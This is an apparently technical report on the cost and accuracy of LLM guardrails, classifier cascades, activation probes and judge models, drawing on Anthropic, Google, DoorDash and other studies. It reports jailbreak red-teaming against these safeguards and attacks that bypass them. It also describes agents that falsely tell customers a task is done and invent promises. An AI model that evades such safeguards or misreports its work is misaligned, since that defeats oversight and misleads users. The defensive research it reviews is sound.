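Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how much compute a guardrail uses and how far a developer can reduce that amount. The first system, from 2025, was meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its developers worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every forbidden question in a field such as chemical weapons.

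The "constitution" in the system's name is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated example questions and answers for the items on the list, and other programs translated and rephrased them. Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned two classifiers on these examples, one for inputs and one for outputs. The permitted items matter as much as the forbidden ones, because they teach the classifiers not to block harmless content such as school chemistry.

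Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype guardrail that an estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with the improved guardrail.

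In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the guarded model refused about 19 more than the unguarded model. This increase of 0.38 percentage points could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people tried to break the system, and one found a universal jailbreak.

The two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues calculated this figure from Anthropic's prices per token and did not measure latency. The exchanges they sampled averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of output. The classifiers processed both once, so input made up 97% of the tokens they processed. A shop's chatbot may also have far more input than output if its instructions, retrieved articles and earlier messages go into every prompt. Its operator can save a good deal by giving the guard only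 the draft reply, the question and the relevant policy.

### The cost of a cascade

A cascade like DoorDash's reduces the bill. Its average cost per message is:

**cost of first stage + escalation rate × cost of second stage**

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built such a cascade at Anthropic. The first stage used about a third as much compute per message as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per message, the cascade averages 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

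By this calculation, the cascade uses 57% less compute than running the second stage on every message. It saves compute unless the first stage escalates more than two thirds of messages. Because the first stage runs on every message, the cascade's compute can't fall below 0.333 of that baseline, even with no escalations. Once the escalation rate is down to 10%, the operator can save more by reducing the first stage's compute than by escalating fewer messages.

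In the worked example, the 10% rate would send 10,000 of the 100,000 daily drafts to the compute-heavy second stage. Only 500 drafts are bad, so nearly all of these escalations would be unnecessary. They use compute but don't annoy anyone, because the second stage can still clear a good draft. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first stage to flag the great majority of known attacks. It could not miss many, because the second stage never sees what the first lets through. If the shop's first stage missed 5% of the bad drafts, 25 would reach customers every day, however good the second stage was.

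The same formula gives the average delay. If the first stage takes 25 milliseconds, the second takes 650, and 5.5% of requests are escalated, the average is 61 milliseconds. No customer waits that long, because 94.5% of requests take 25 milliseconds and the rest take 675. The P90 is also 25 milliseconds, so the second stage's delay shows up only at a higher percentile such as the P99.

### From 150 to 3.5

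Cunningham and colleagues developed the system that used the least compute in steps. They first rebuilt the 2025 design as a baseline, then replaced its two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request. A check that reads only the reply lacks the context to judge it, because an answer like "Yes, you still can" is correct for some questions and wrong or dangerous for others. The exchange classifier was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute. They then built the cascade, and finally a version whose first stage, an *activation probe*, used even less compute.

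Outside testers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, an attack is serious if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (baseline = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test attempts | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
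| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but most of this saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, which cut the compute for the second-stage classifier alone by a factor of three. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself, while the formula predicts 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the gap, though their figures for relative compute and escalation rate are approximate.

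The final step fits the formula better. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so average compute is about 0.055, a 7.9-fold reduction from 0.433. The reported reduction is about eightfold, and about fortyfold compared with the exchange classifier. Because the probe uses so little, total compute depends almost entirely on the escalation rate. If unusual traffic doubled the escalation rate, this guardrail would use twice as much compute, whereas the earlier cascade would use only 23% more.

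The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the baseline guardrail's compute, but a company's budget depends more on how much compute a guardrail uses relative to the main model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a figure of about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost. One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but with only one event, the 95% interval runs from nearly zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of all the other systems. Anthropic also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between tests. Testers in the reward program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade without a probe, but experts outside the program did.

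### How an activation probe works

To write a reply, a language model converts each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. The final layer's activations determine the next token. The activations that the model computes along the way contain information about the text, including whether it is heading toward forbidden content.

A linear probe uses the main model's activations to detect harmful exchanges. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by training on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra work is the sum. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4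 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

The probe produces a new score at every token, and a single false spike could cut off a good reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens during training. In deployment they use a running average, which requires storing only one number. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Their training method therefore gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so a low score on a harmless opening barely counts as an error.

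In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small classifier previously used as the first stage and almost as well as the larger second-stage classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The final system therefore relies on the probe alone only when the probe's score is low. Otherwise it also runs the larger classifier and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination performs better than either alone because the two make partly different mistakes.

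A company that uses a model through an API usually can't build a probe, because it receives the model's text but not its activations. The model's provider can build one, as can a company that runs an open model itself. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so replacing the model means training a new probe.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. In the paper, this figure includes refusals of harmful queries, so it is a flag rate rather than a false-block rate. Anthropic's announcement, however, describes it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries".

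The false-block rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, because wrongly flagged queries are only some of those flagged and nearly all traffic is harmless. It may be lower, depending on how many flagged queries were harmful.

Anthropic also presents the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. But the rebuilt baseline flagged only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. Both intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. The last step saved compute but did not clearly reduce false blocks.

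A shop's own guardrail is likely to have a higher flag rate than this. The one in the worked example flags 948 of 100,000 drafts, or 0.95%, because it checks for ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than requests about weapons.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind them. Unlike Anthropic's probes, Google's check only the user's input, not the model's replies.

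The cascades also differ in what they escalate. Anthropic's system escalates everything above one threshold, while Kramár and colleagues use two. Their probe passes inputs with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. This saves compute on obvious violations, but if the probe wrongly gives an input a very high score, it can block a customer without a check by the language model.

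One cascade, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage, made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade formula implies that it escalated at most about 2% of inputs to Flash, assuming the escalated inputs were of average length. The error was lower still when 8% were escalated. However, the uncertainty ranges are wide and many overlap.

Very long inputs were the difficult part because the probes were trained on short texts, and some test inputs contained more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows three ways of combining the per-token values into a single score.

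| Method | Ordinary short inputs flagged | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmful multi-turn inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe, highest single tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

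Averaging token scores over the whole input dilutes a short harmful passage until it can't be detected. Taking the highest single score finds the passage, but among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, some will also score high by chance. Averaging over short stretches of tokens and taking the highest average avoids both problems, much as Anthropic's smoothing does. Training on long inputs also worked, but it made training take 22 times as much compute.

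The chosen probe still missed about a quarter of the harmful conversations that developed over several turns, nearly twice as many as Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues also report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. In the shop, a probe that wrongly flags 0.7% of short inputs would flag about 700 messages in 100,000 by mistake. That is a reason to use the probe as a first stage and let a second stage decide what to block.

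### When the guardrail doesn't answer

These delays apply only when the guard returns a verdict. A guard can also crash, lose its network connection, reject an input as too long, or refuse to judge it. In Anthropic's public trial, the language model that graded the results refused about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one question. The application therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. The rule can either let the message through unchecked (failing open) or give the customer the fallback (failing closed).

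The time limit itself leaves some drafts without a verdict. If the shop sets the limit at the guardrail's P99 latency, about 1,000 of its 100,000 daily drafts get no verdict. If those drafts are typical, 5 are bad and 995 are good.

| Rule for the 1,000 drafts | Bad replies delivered per day | Good replies blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | about 55 | about 493 |
| Fail closed | about 50 | about 1,488 |

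Failing closed prevents about five bad replies a day but replaces about 995 good ones with the fallback, which isn't worth it for questions about returns periods. A longer time limit is often better than failing open or closed, since an extra half second is only a small inconvenience for the 1% of customers with the slowest responses.

During an hour-long guardrail outage with average traffic, the chatbot drafts about 4,170 replies, about 21 of them bad. Failing open delivers all 21 instead of the usual 2, and failing closed means that nobody gets a normal reply for that hour. The shop might still prefer to fail open if a wrong returns period costs it no more than a refund. It could also keep a simple backup rule, such as a search for card numbers, and send only questions about money to staff.

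An application should fail closed when one bad message can do serious harm. For example, a chatbot that advises on medicine doses should fail closed because a patient can wait or call a pharmacist. A tool that issues refunds or deletes accounts should also fail closed, even in a shop whose chat replies fail open, because a delayed refund is easier to put right than a wrong one.

Failing open is also dangerous where people try to defeat the guardrail, because they can cause missing verdicts on purpose. Kramár and colleagues saw a version of this when they had an automated system search for prompts that would get past the defenses. It sometimes found prompts that crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack. They changed the scoring to count it as a failed one. Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software could let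 attacks bypass their classifiers, and they recommend end-to-end testing. For an operator, that includes switching the guardrail off in a test environment to check that the application follows the chosen rule.

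## What a judge model sees and what it misses

In the worked example, the guardrail lets 50 bad replies a day through to customers. A judge model may read some of them afterwards, along with far more good ones. Like a guardrail, it can flag the 60-day promise as wrong only if it also receives the returns policy.

### From transcript to verdict

*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how DoorDash prompts a judge model to decide whether a chatbot followed a policy. The judge receives the policy and the full conversation, including the chatbot's tool calls and their results. It returns "true" or "false", with its reasoning. In the kettle case, the judge would read the customer's messages, the returns policy and the reply promising 60 days, and should answer "false".

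Warne and colleagues argue that one language model can check another because verifying one narrow behavior is easier than handling a whole support case. That is plausible for checking whether the chatbot mentioned every refund option, but less so for judging whether a customer deserved an exception. To test each judge, people label a sample of conversations as pass or fail, and the judge scores the same sample. Developers then revise the prompt until the judge's sensitivity and precision (the share of its flags that are right) are high enough. Warne and colleagues don't publish the thresholds or the results.

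Ask DoorDash, an ordering agent for restaurants and groceries, stores every message, tool call and on-screen element, so the full record of a conversation can be very long. In *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)*, Xu, Flores and Jain (2026) explain how scripts strip out the clutter and give the judge only the evidence each criterion needs. The judge receives the agent's claim and the tool output behind it when checking for false statements, and the recommendations and original request when assessing variety. If the scripts remove evidence the judge needs, it can't give a sound verdict. Xu and colleagues say that a real share of flagged failures are faults in the evaluation system, usually a wrong flag from the judge or a gap in the record.

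Their judge first decides whether a criterion applies, so that a recipe request doesn't fail for lacking a step that only reorders need. But this can also make the judge miss faults. If it wrongly decides that the kettle conversation isn't about returns, it never checks the returns period.

DoorDash's criteria are yes-or-no questions, while other companies also use scales. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) shows a sample verdict on an answer from Dropbox's workplace assistant. The answer scores 4 for factual accuracy, 1 for citations, 5 for clarity and 4 for formatting. The judge's explanation is that the answer referred to a source missing from its context, a fault that the average score of 3.5 would hide.

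Dropbox therefore blocks a software change if a citation is missing or a numerical measure, such as latency, is outside its limit. Scores for tone or narrative quality only go to a dashboard. On live traffic, the judge scores a sample in parallel with users' requests, which adds no delay, and a sharp drop in scores alerts the team.

DoorDash's judge model grades about 2,000 Ask DoorDash sessions a day. The team groups the failures by criterion to see which are most common, and a coding agent examines the records and proposes fixes. In one case, daily scoring showed a jump in replies that mentioned tool names or used phrases such as "in parallel", which made the shopping assistant sound like a programmer. The team rewrote the prompt, and these replies became less common, first in simulation and then in live traffic.

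### One reply or a whole conversation

A stray tool name is visible in a single message, but some faults appear only when messages are compared. Suppose a customer says at the start of a chat that she bought a kettle 40 days ago. Three messages later, the chatbot tells her that the shop accepts returns within 30 days and offers to email her a return label. The stated policy is correct, and only her first message shows that she shouldn't get the label. A judge that scores each reply separately would pass this reply.

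*Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) includes a judge model's verdict on a whole conversation. A simulated customer reports that three cookies and the pulled pork are missing from an order. The chatbot offers a $55 credit, a $55 refund, or redelivery with a $10 credit, repeats these options when the customer asks how they differ, and eventually issues the refund. The judge passes the conversation on four criteria, including recognizing the problem and not inventing facts, but fails it for breaking policy and for being verbose, repetitive and robotic. A judge that saw only one reply could hardly detect the repetition. The published verdict gives no reason for the policy failure, so a reader can't tell whether the chatbot or the judge was wrong.

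Failure rates per reply and per conversation are not directly comparable. If 0.5% of replies are bad and each conversation contains six replies, about 3% of conversations contain at least one bad reply, assuming the faults are independent. An operator who switched from judging replies to judging conversations would see the failure rate rise about sixfold even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

### DoorDash's guardrail, judge and human reviewers

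DoorDash's 2024 chatbot for couriers had both a guardrail and a judge. Jia and colleagues first tried a more sophisticated guardrail model, but it was too slow and used too many tokens, so they replaced it with a two-step check. A draft passes if it is similar enough to some segment of a help article. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the draft is supported by the articles, fits the conversation and complies with company policy.

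Because the similarity check runs first, a draft that only changes 30 days to 60 could pass it and never reach the language model. Jia and colleagues don't report how often the similarity check passes a wrong draft.

| | Guardrail | Judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before delivery | After delivery | After delivery |
| Material | Every draft, with the help articles | Chat transcripts | A random selection of transcripts |
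| Looks for | Unsupported, incoherent or non-compliant replies | Faults in retrieval, accuracy, language, coherence and relevance | Quality problems and errors in the automated scores |
| Result | Delivery, another attempt or a human agent | Better articles, prompts and monitoring rules | Corrections to the automated evaluation |

The team chose the judge's five aspects after reading thousands of transcripts. The team also asks the judge open-ended questions, collects the problems that come up often, and turns these into fixed questions or rules. The open-ended questions can reveal faults that nobody thought to list, which the team can then count using the fixed ones. The team needs the human reviewers because the guardrail and the judge can make the same mistake. If both rely on an outdated help article, both will approve the wrong returns period.

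Jia and colleagues claim that the guardrail reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't describe how they measured these reductions, how many replies they examined or who decided what counted as a hallucination. They also give no false-block rate. Without one, the 90% figure means little, because blocking nine in ten replies at random would also reduce hallucinations by 90%.

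The company's 2026 posts also report 90% fewer hallucinations after a different change, in which Warne and colleagues reorganized the information the chatbot receives from its tools. They used a judge to measure the reduction in simulated conversations. They say the result carried over into production but give no production figures. The developers had also used this judge's pass rate as their target, so part of the gain may reflect replies fitted to the judge's criteria rather than fewer hallucinations.

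Gong and Bamba offer some evidence that such simulations are realistic. In their test, 46% of 302 simulated conversations ended in escalation to a human agent, compared with 44% of 175 real ones. The similar rates support using the simulator to test escalation, but the faults that led to escalation could be quite different in the simulated and real conversations.

### Warnings that never reached the gate

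Zhang and colleagues also had people review test conversations with Lumivate's ordering agent, which serves a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent fills a cart, answers product questions and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. Each generated conversation, or "round", had five to nine customer messages.

The judge gave each round a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate decided whether the round failed. In a batch of 100 rounds, the gate failed none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate therefore caught 0 of 23 defects, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 14.3% for its sensitivity.

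Reviewers had also found nine recurring problems in the first 31 of those rounds, and the automated system caught two of them (22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%). Zhang and colleagues credit these two to the gate, but the gate failed no rounds in the batch, so both must have come from a separate log of the judge's low scores.

The judge model had flagged many possible faults in its notes. By a keyword count, 114 of its 125 notes on a separate corpus of 220 rounds concerned the cart or the confirmation step. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and confirms the order anyway. The agent should check the items in the cart against the allergy before it accepts the confirmation. The judge classified faults of this kind as brand voice problems.

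One cause was that the judge's criteria were incomplete. Reviewers identified 30 recurring problems across all the batches, and 15 concerned tracking the order, respecting limits such as the confirmation step, recovering from errors, or safety. The judge had no category for any of these, and it put 113 of its 114 notes about the cart or confirmation under brand voice.

The other cause was that no score or note from the judge could make the gate fail a round. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a gate that used the brand-voice score would apparently have failed many of these rounds, though it would have wrongly attributed the failures to brand voice. This suggests that better criteria are not a prerequisite for the notes to reach the gate, although Zhang and colleagues say they are. Better criteria would mainly help the engineers see what to fix.

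Connecting the notes directly to the gate might have made it act on many notes that were wrong. In a separate check, two people labelled 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output, and between them they found defects in 16 (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of its 220 rounds. The two samples may differ, but the gap suggests that many notes were false alarms. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many were right.

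The study covers only one agent, and the 23 defects come from one analyst's review. The generator produced unusually many conversations with faults that span several messages, so ordinary traffic would probably contain fewer. The gate's count of zero is more certain than the sample size implies, because the code gave it no way to respond to poor quality. A count that is always zero can't be used to estimate the true failure rate.

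### Judging the reply or the steps behind it

An agent can do the wrong thing and still send a faultless reply. It might refund the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how often judges catch such faults. He built a simulated support desk, generated correct runs and inserted one fault at a time, so he knew which runs were faulty. One judge received only the customer's request and the final reply. Another used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, but received every step and an instruction to check each one.

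| Runs | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a faulty step but an unchanged reply | 34–76%, depending on the fault | 100% |
| 50 that stop too early | 100% | 96% |
| 50 with an invented promise in the reply | 50% | 18% |
| 100 correct runs | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge detected none of these faults, although it flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs (first row). It received the same text for a faulty run as for the correct run that Mohammadi had altered to make it, and it gave both the same verdict. The percentages therefore show only how often it flags correct runs of that kind. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every correct one. Because of this problem, Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the matching correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones.

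By that measure, both larger judges did badly on invented promises. The reply-only judge flagged 50% of replies with an invented promise, but also 34% of the same replies without it, a difference of 16 percentage points. The step-checking judge reached 18 points, nearly all from one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher. It caught that sentence in all 8 replies that contained it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42. In one run, the reply included a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge went through all six steps and marked the run correct.

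The 60-day promise is this kind of fault. Showing a judge the whole record doesn't ensure that it will compare the reply with the policy, so the shop should make that comparison a separate criterion. The shop may not need a judge for procedural faults. Eight programmed rules caught every fault in four of Mohammadi's six categories and flagged no correct runs, but they missed every invented promise.

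### Agents that claim to have finished

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what he calls false success, where an agent tells a customer a task is done but the database shows that it isn't. His main data are 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a simulation of airline, retail and telecom customer service. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with a false claim of success.

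He tested five judge models with several prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the best judge scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones. A simple classifier that used the words and word pairs in the agent's closing message scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, and a judge took about four seconds.

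The judges tended to treat confident language as proof. They rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success. The judge that scored best wasn't given the closing message, and adding the full task specification didn't improve its score.

When each method flagged 5% of runs for human review, the classifier found 51% of the false successes and the judge 6%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. Advani also reports that 72% of the classifier's flags and 56% of the judge's were right, and these figures are linked:

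**sensitivity = precision × flag rate ÷ base rate**

The formula gives a base rate of about 7% for the classifier and 47% for the judge, so the two sets of figures evidently come from different mixes of runs. This fits Advani's description of his data, in which false successes make up 7% of the full collection, excluding other failures, but nearly half of the smaller set he built to test the judges on the same distinction. In that smaller set, even a perfect judge that flagged 5% of runs could find only about 11% of the false successes. The judge's 6% is still poor, because flagging 5% of runs at random would find 5% of them. But the scores of 0.64 and 0.83 are a fairer comparison than 6% and 51%.

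Neither Advani's results nor Mohammadi's apply directly to a shop's chatbot. Both tested simulated tasks, most of which end in a database state that a program can check. Many customers only want information, and a wrong answer about returns doesn't change a database. The results also depend on the mix of faults. When Mohammadi let a model run the agent without inserted faults, 13 of 60 runs failed his automatic checks, all by stopping too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 failed runs, but also 18 of the 47 that passed. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the failed runs and 4 of those that passed.

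Newer judge models may do better than Mohammadi's and Advani's, which all date from 2024 or 2025. Mohammadi's were also small. Advani's classifier depends on the vocabulary of its field. Its score fell to 0.67 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind brought a similar classifier back to about 0.8. If a shop's chatbot announces a refund, the most reliable check is to look in the refund system.

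### When the judge's standard shifts

Operators watch the judge's scores to see whether the chatbot is improving, which works only while the judge applies the same standard. If the worked example's judge dropped from 98% specificity to 97%, it would wrongly flag 50% more good replies, and the chatbot would seem worse. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* also warns that judges score identical inputs differently from run to run, so a 2% change in scores may come from the model or from the judge.

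Replacing the judge with a newer version can change much more. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. The new Gemma was stricter on examples chosen to be clearly good or bad, but not clearly stricter on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still listed defects and wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

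Commercial models show similar shifts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that agreement with human graders moved in no consistent direction across five model updates. It rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. Larger models aren't reliably better judges either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found a robust improvement only from 1.7 to 4 billion.

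The judge's standard also depends on its prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced change by keeping the same model and scale but telling the judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work. The software that runs the model can also affect its verdicts. After a software update, Mohammadi's reply-only judge gave the same verdict as before on only 289 of 400 runs.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples. If its scores collapse to nearly the same value, the operator shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples differently from the old judge, the operator has to rescore the older material. If only the average has moved, converting the scale is enough. They studied research proposals, and the Mistral judge's scores did not collapse on a set of code reviews, so an operator would need to test with its own transcripts.

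A fixed set of labelled examples can't detect every change in how well a judge agrees with people. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement because customers ask new questions or the company changes its policy. If the shop extends its returns period to 60 days and the judge's instructions still say 30, the judge will start flagging correct replies, while its results on the old examples stay the same. Only newly labelled conversations reveal this, so Dropbox's engineers label a fresh sample every few weeks. Correcting the prompt can fix one kind of error but introduce mistakes in cases the judge used to get right.

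### Favoring related models

A judge may also overrate text from its own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, each from a different open model family, on choosing between pairs of answers. No judge assessed its own answers, but each family's answers did better with that family's judge than with the other three. The advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and remained after controlling for answer quality. Familiarity seems to explain part of it, since the judges could predict text from their own family more easily.

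*Play Favorites* (2025) found that commercial judges from the Claude and GPT families also tend to give higher scores to models from their own families, after accounting for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar preference in judges of medical answers, even when they didn't know who had written each answer. Its results, together with earlier work, suggest that better scoring criteria won't remove the preference.

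Most of this evidence comes from comparisons and rankings, not from yes-or-no verdicts on single replies. Awuni and colleagues also found that the judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. A judge that reads one conversation at a time can't make that error, but it could still be lenient toward models from its own family. If it is, a company that uses related models for its chatbot and its judge would see fewer flags than it should.

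The preference matters most when an operator compares models from different families. Xu and colleagues made such a comparison when they considered moving Ask DoorDash from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judge's scores dropped sharply at first, and the team traced the drop to prompts and tool formats that suited Claude. After fixing these, they found the two models equal in quality. They don't name the model behind their judge. If it belonged to either family, an advantage of a few percentage points could have hidden a real difference or created a false one, and the team would need human labels on replies from both models to check.

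## How much traffic a judge must see

The judge in the worked example scores 5% of the replies that customers receive. An operator can use such a sample to find individual bad replies, so that staff can contact the customer and fix the cause, or to estimate how common bad replies are. To find bad replies, the operator should pick the ones most likely to be bad, but estimating their share requires knowing every reply's chance of selection, because otherwise the result can't be extended to the rest of the traffic.

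### The chance of catching a bad reply

The judge catches a bad reply only if the reply is in the sample and the judge flags it. With *s* for the sampled share and *Se* for the judge's sensitivity, this happens with probability *s* × *Se*. The judge misses all of *k* bad replies with probability (1 − *s* × *Se*)^*k*, which gives:

**chance of catching at least one of k bad replies = 1 − (1 − s × Se)^k**

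In the worked example, *s* × *Se* is 5% × 70%, or 3.5%. If the chatbot sends one grave reply, the judge has a 3.5% chance of catching it. The judge has an 83% chance of catching at least one of the 50 bad replies that get past the guardrail each day.

| Share judged | One bad reply caught | At least one of 10 | At least one of 50 | False flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 7% | 30% | about 20 |
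| 5% | 3.5% | 30% | 83% | about 99 |
| 20% | 14% | 78% | over 99.9% | about 396 |
| 100% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 1,980 |

A small sample can reveal a fault that recurs throughout the day, but it will usually miss a rare one. Even a judge that checks every reply has a 30% chance of missing a single seriously bad reply.

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is optimistic for a judge with blind spots. Suppose the judge catches all bad replies of some kinds and none of the others, averaging 70%. If 50 replies contain the same wrong returns period, the chance of catching at least one is 92% if the judge can detect that kind of error, and zero otherwise, however large the sample.

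### Why most flags are wrong

A day's sample of about 4,950 replies contains about 2.5 bad ones, and the judge flags about 1.7 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the good replies, or about 99. Fewer than 2% of its flags are right, so someone who checks 20 flags a day will find a bad reply about once every three days.

The flag rate is 2.03%, and would be 2.00% for a flawless chatbot. If bad replies doubled to 100 a day, the judge would produce fewer than two extra flags a day, while chance alone typically moves the daily flag count by about ten.

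Pinterest has the same problem when it estimates what share of views go to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has done this daily for over a year, using a language model to label a sample of posts. If 0.1% of the content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. The engineers therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false flags, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. The shop should also focus on reducing false flags, because raising its judge's specificity from 98% to 99.8% would remove about 89 of them a day, while raising sensitivity from 70% to 100% would add less than one correct flag a day.

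### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and it works for judges too. The flag rate is made up of correct flags on bad replies and false flags on good ones:

**flag rate = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)**

Here *Sp* is the specificity. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

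**true rate = (flag rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)**

Suppose a faulty update makes the chatbot worse, and the judge now flags 3.36% of the sample. The corrected rate is (0.0336 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0136 ÷ 0.68, or 2%. The denominator measures how well the judge separates bad replies from good ones. If it is zero, the judge flags both equally often and its verdicts contain no information. The closer the denominator is to zero, the more the division magnifies any error in the numerator.

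Operators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, known as a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Its core is the variance of the corrected rate *R*:

**variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/g + R² × Se(1 − Se)/b] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²**

*F* is the flag rate, *n* the number of judged replies, and *g* and *b* the numbers of good and bad replies in the calibration set. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals for the 2% estimate with 4,950 judged replies. These intervals leave out a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues add.

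| Calibration set | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity known exactly | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| 5,000 good and 100 bad replies | 1.0% to 3.0% |
| 500 good and 100 bad replies | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| 100 good and 100 bad replies | 0% to 6.0% |

With 500 good and 100 bad replies labelled, uncertainty about the judge's specificity accounts for 84% of the variance in the estimate. Judging all the traffic instead of 5% would narrow the interval only from ±1.9 to ±1.8 percentage points. Labelling more good replies would narrow it much more, and at this bad rate the best split is about fifteen good replies for each bad one. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using it to choose the split.

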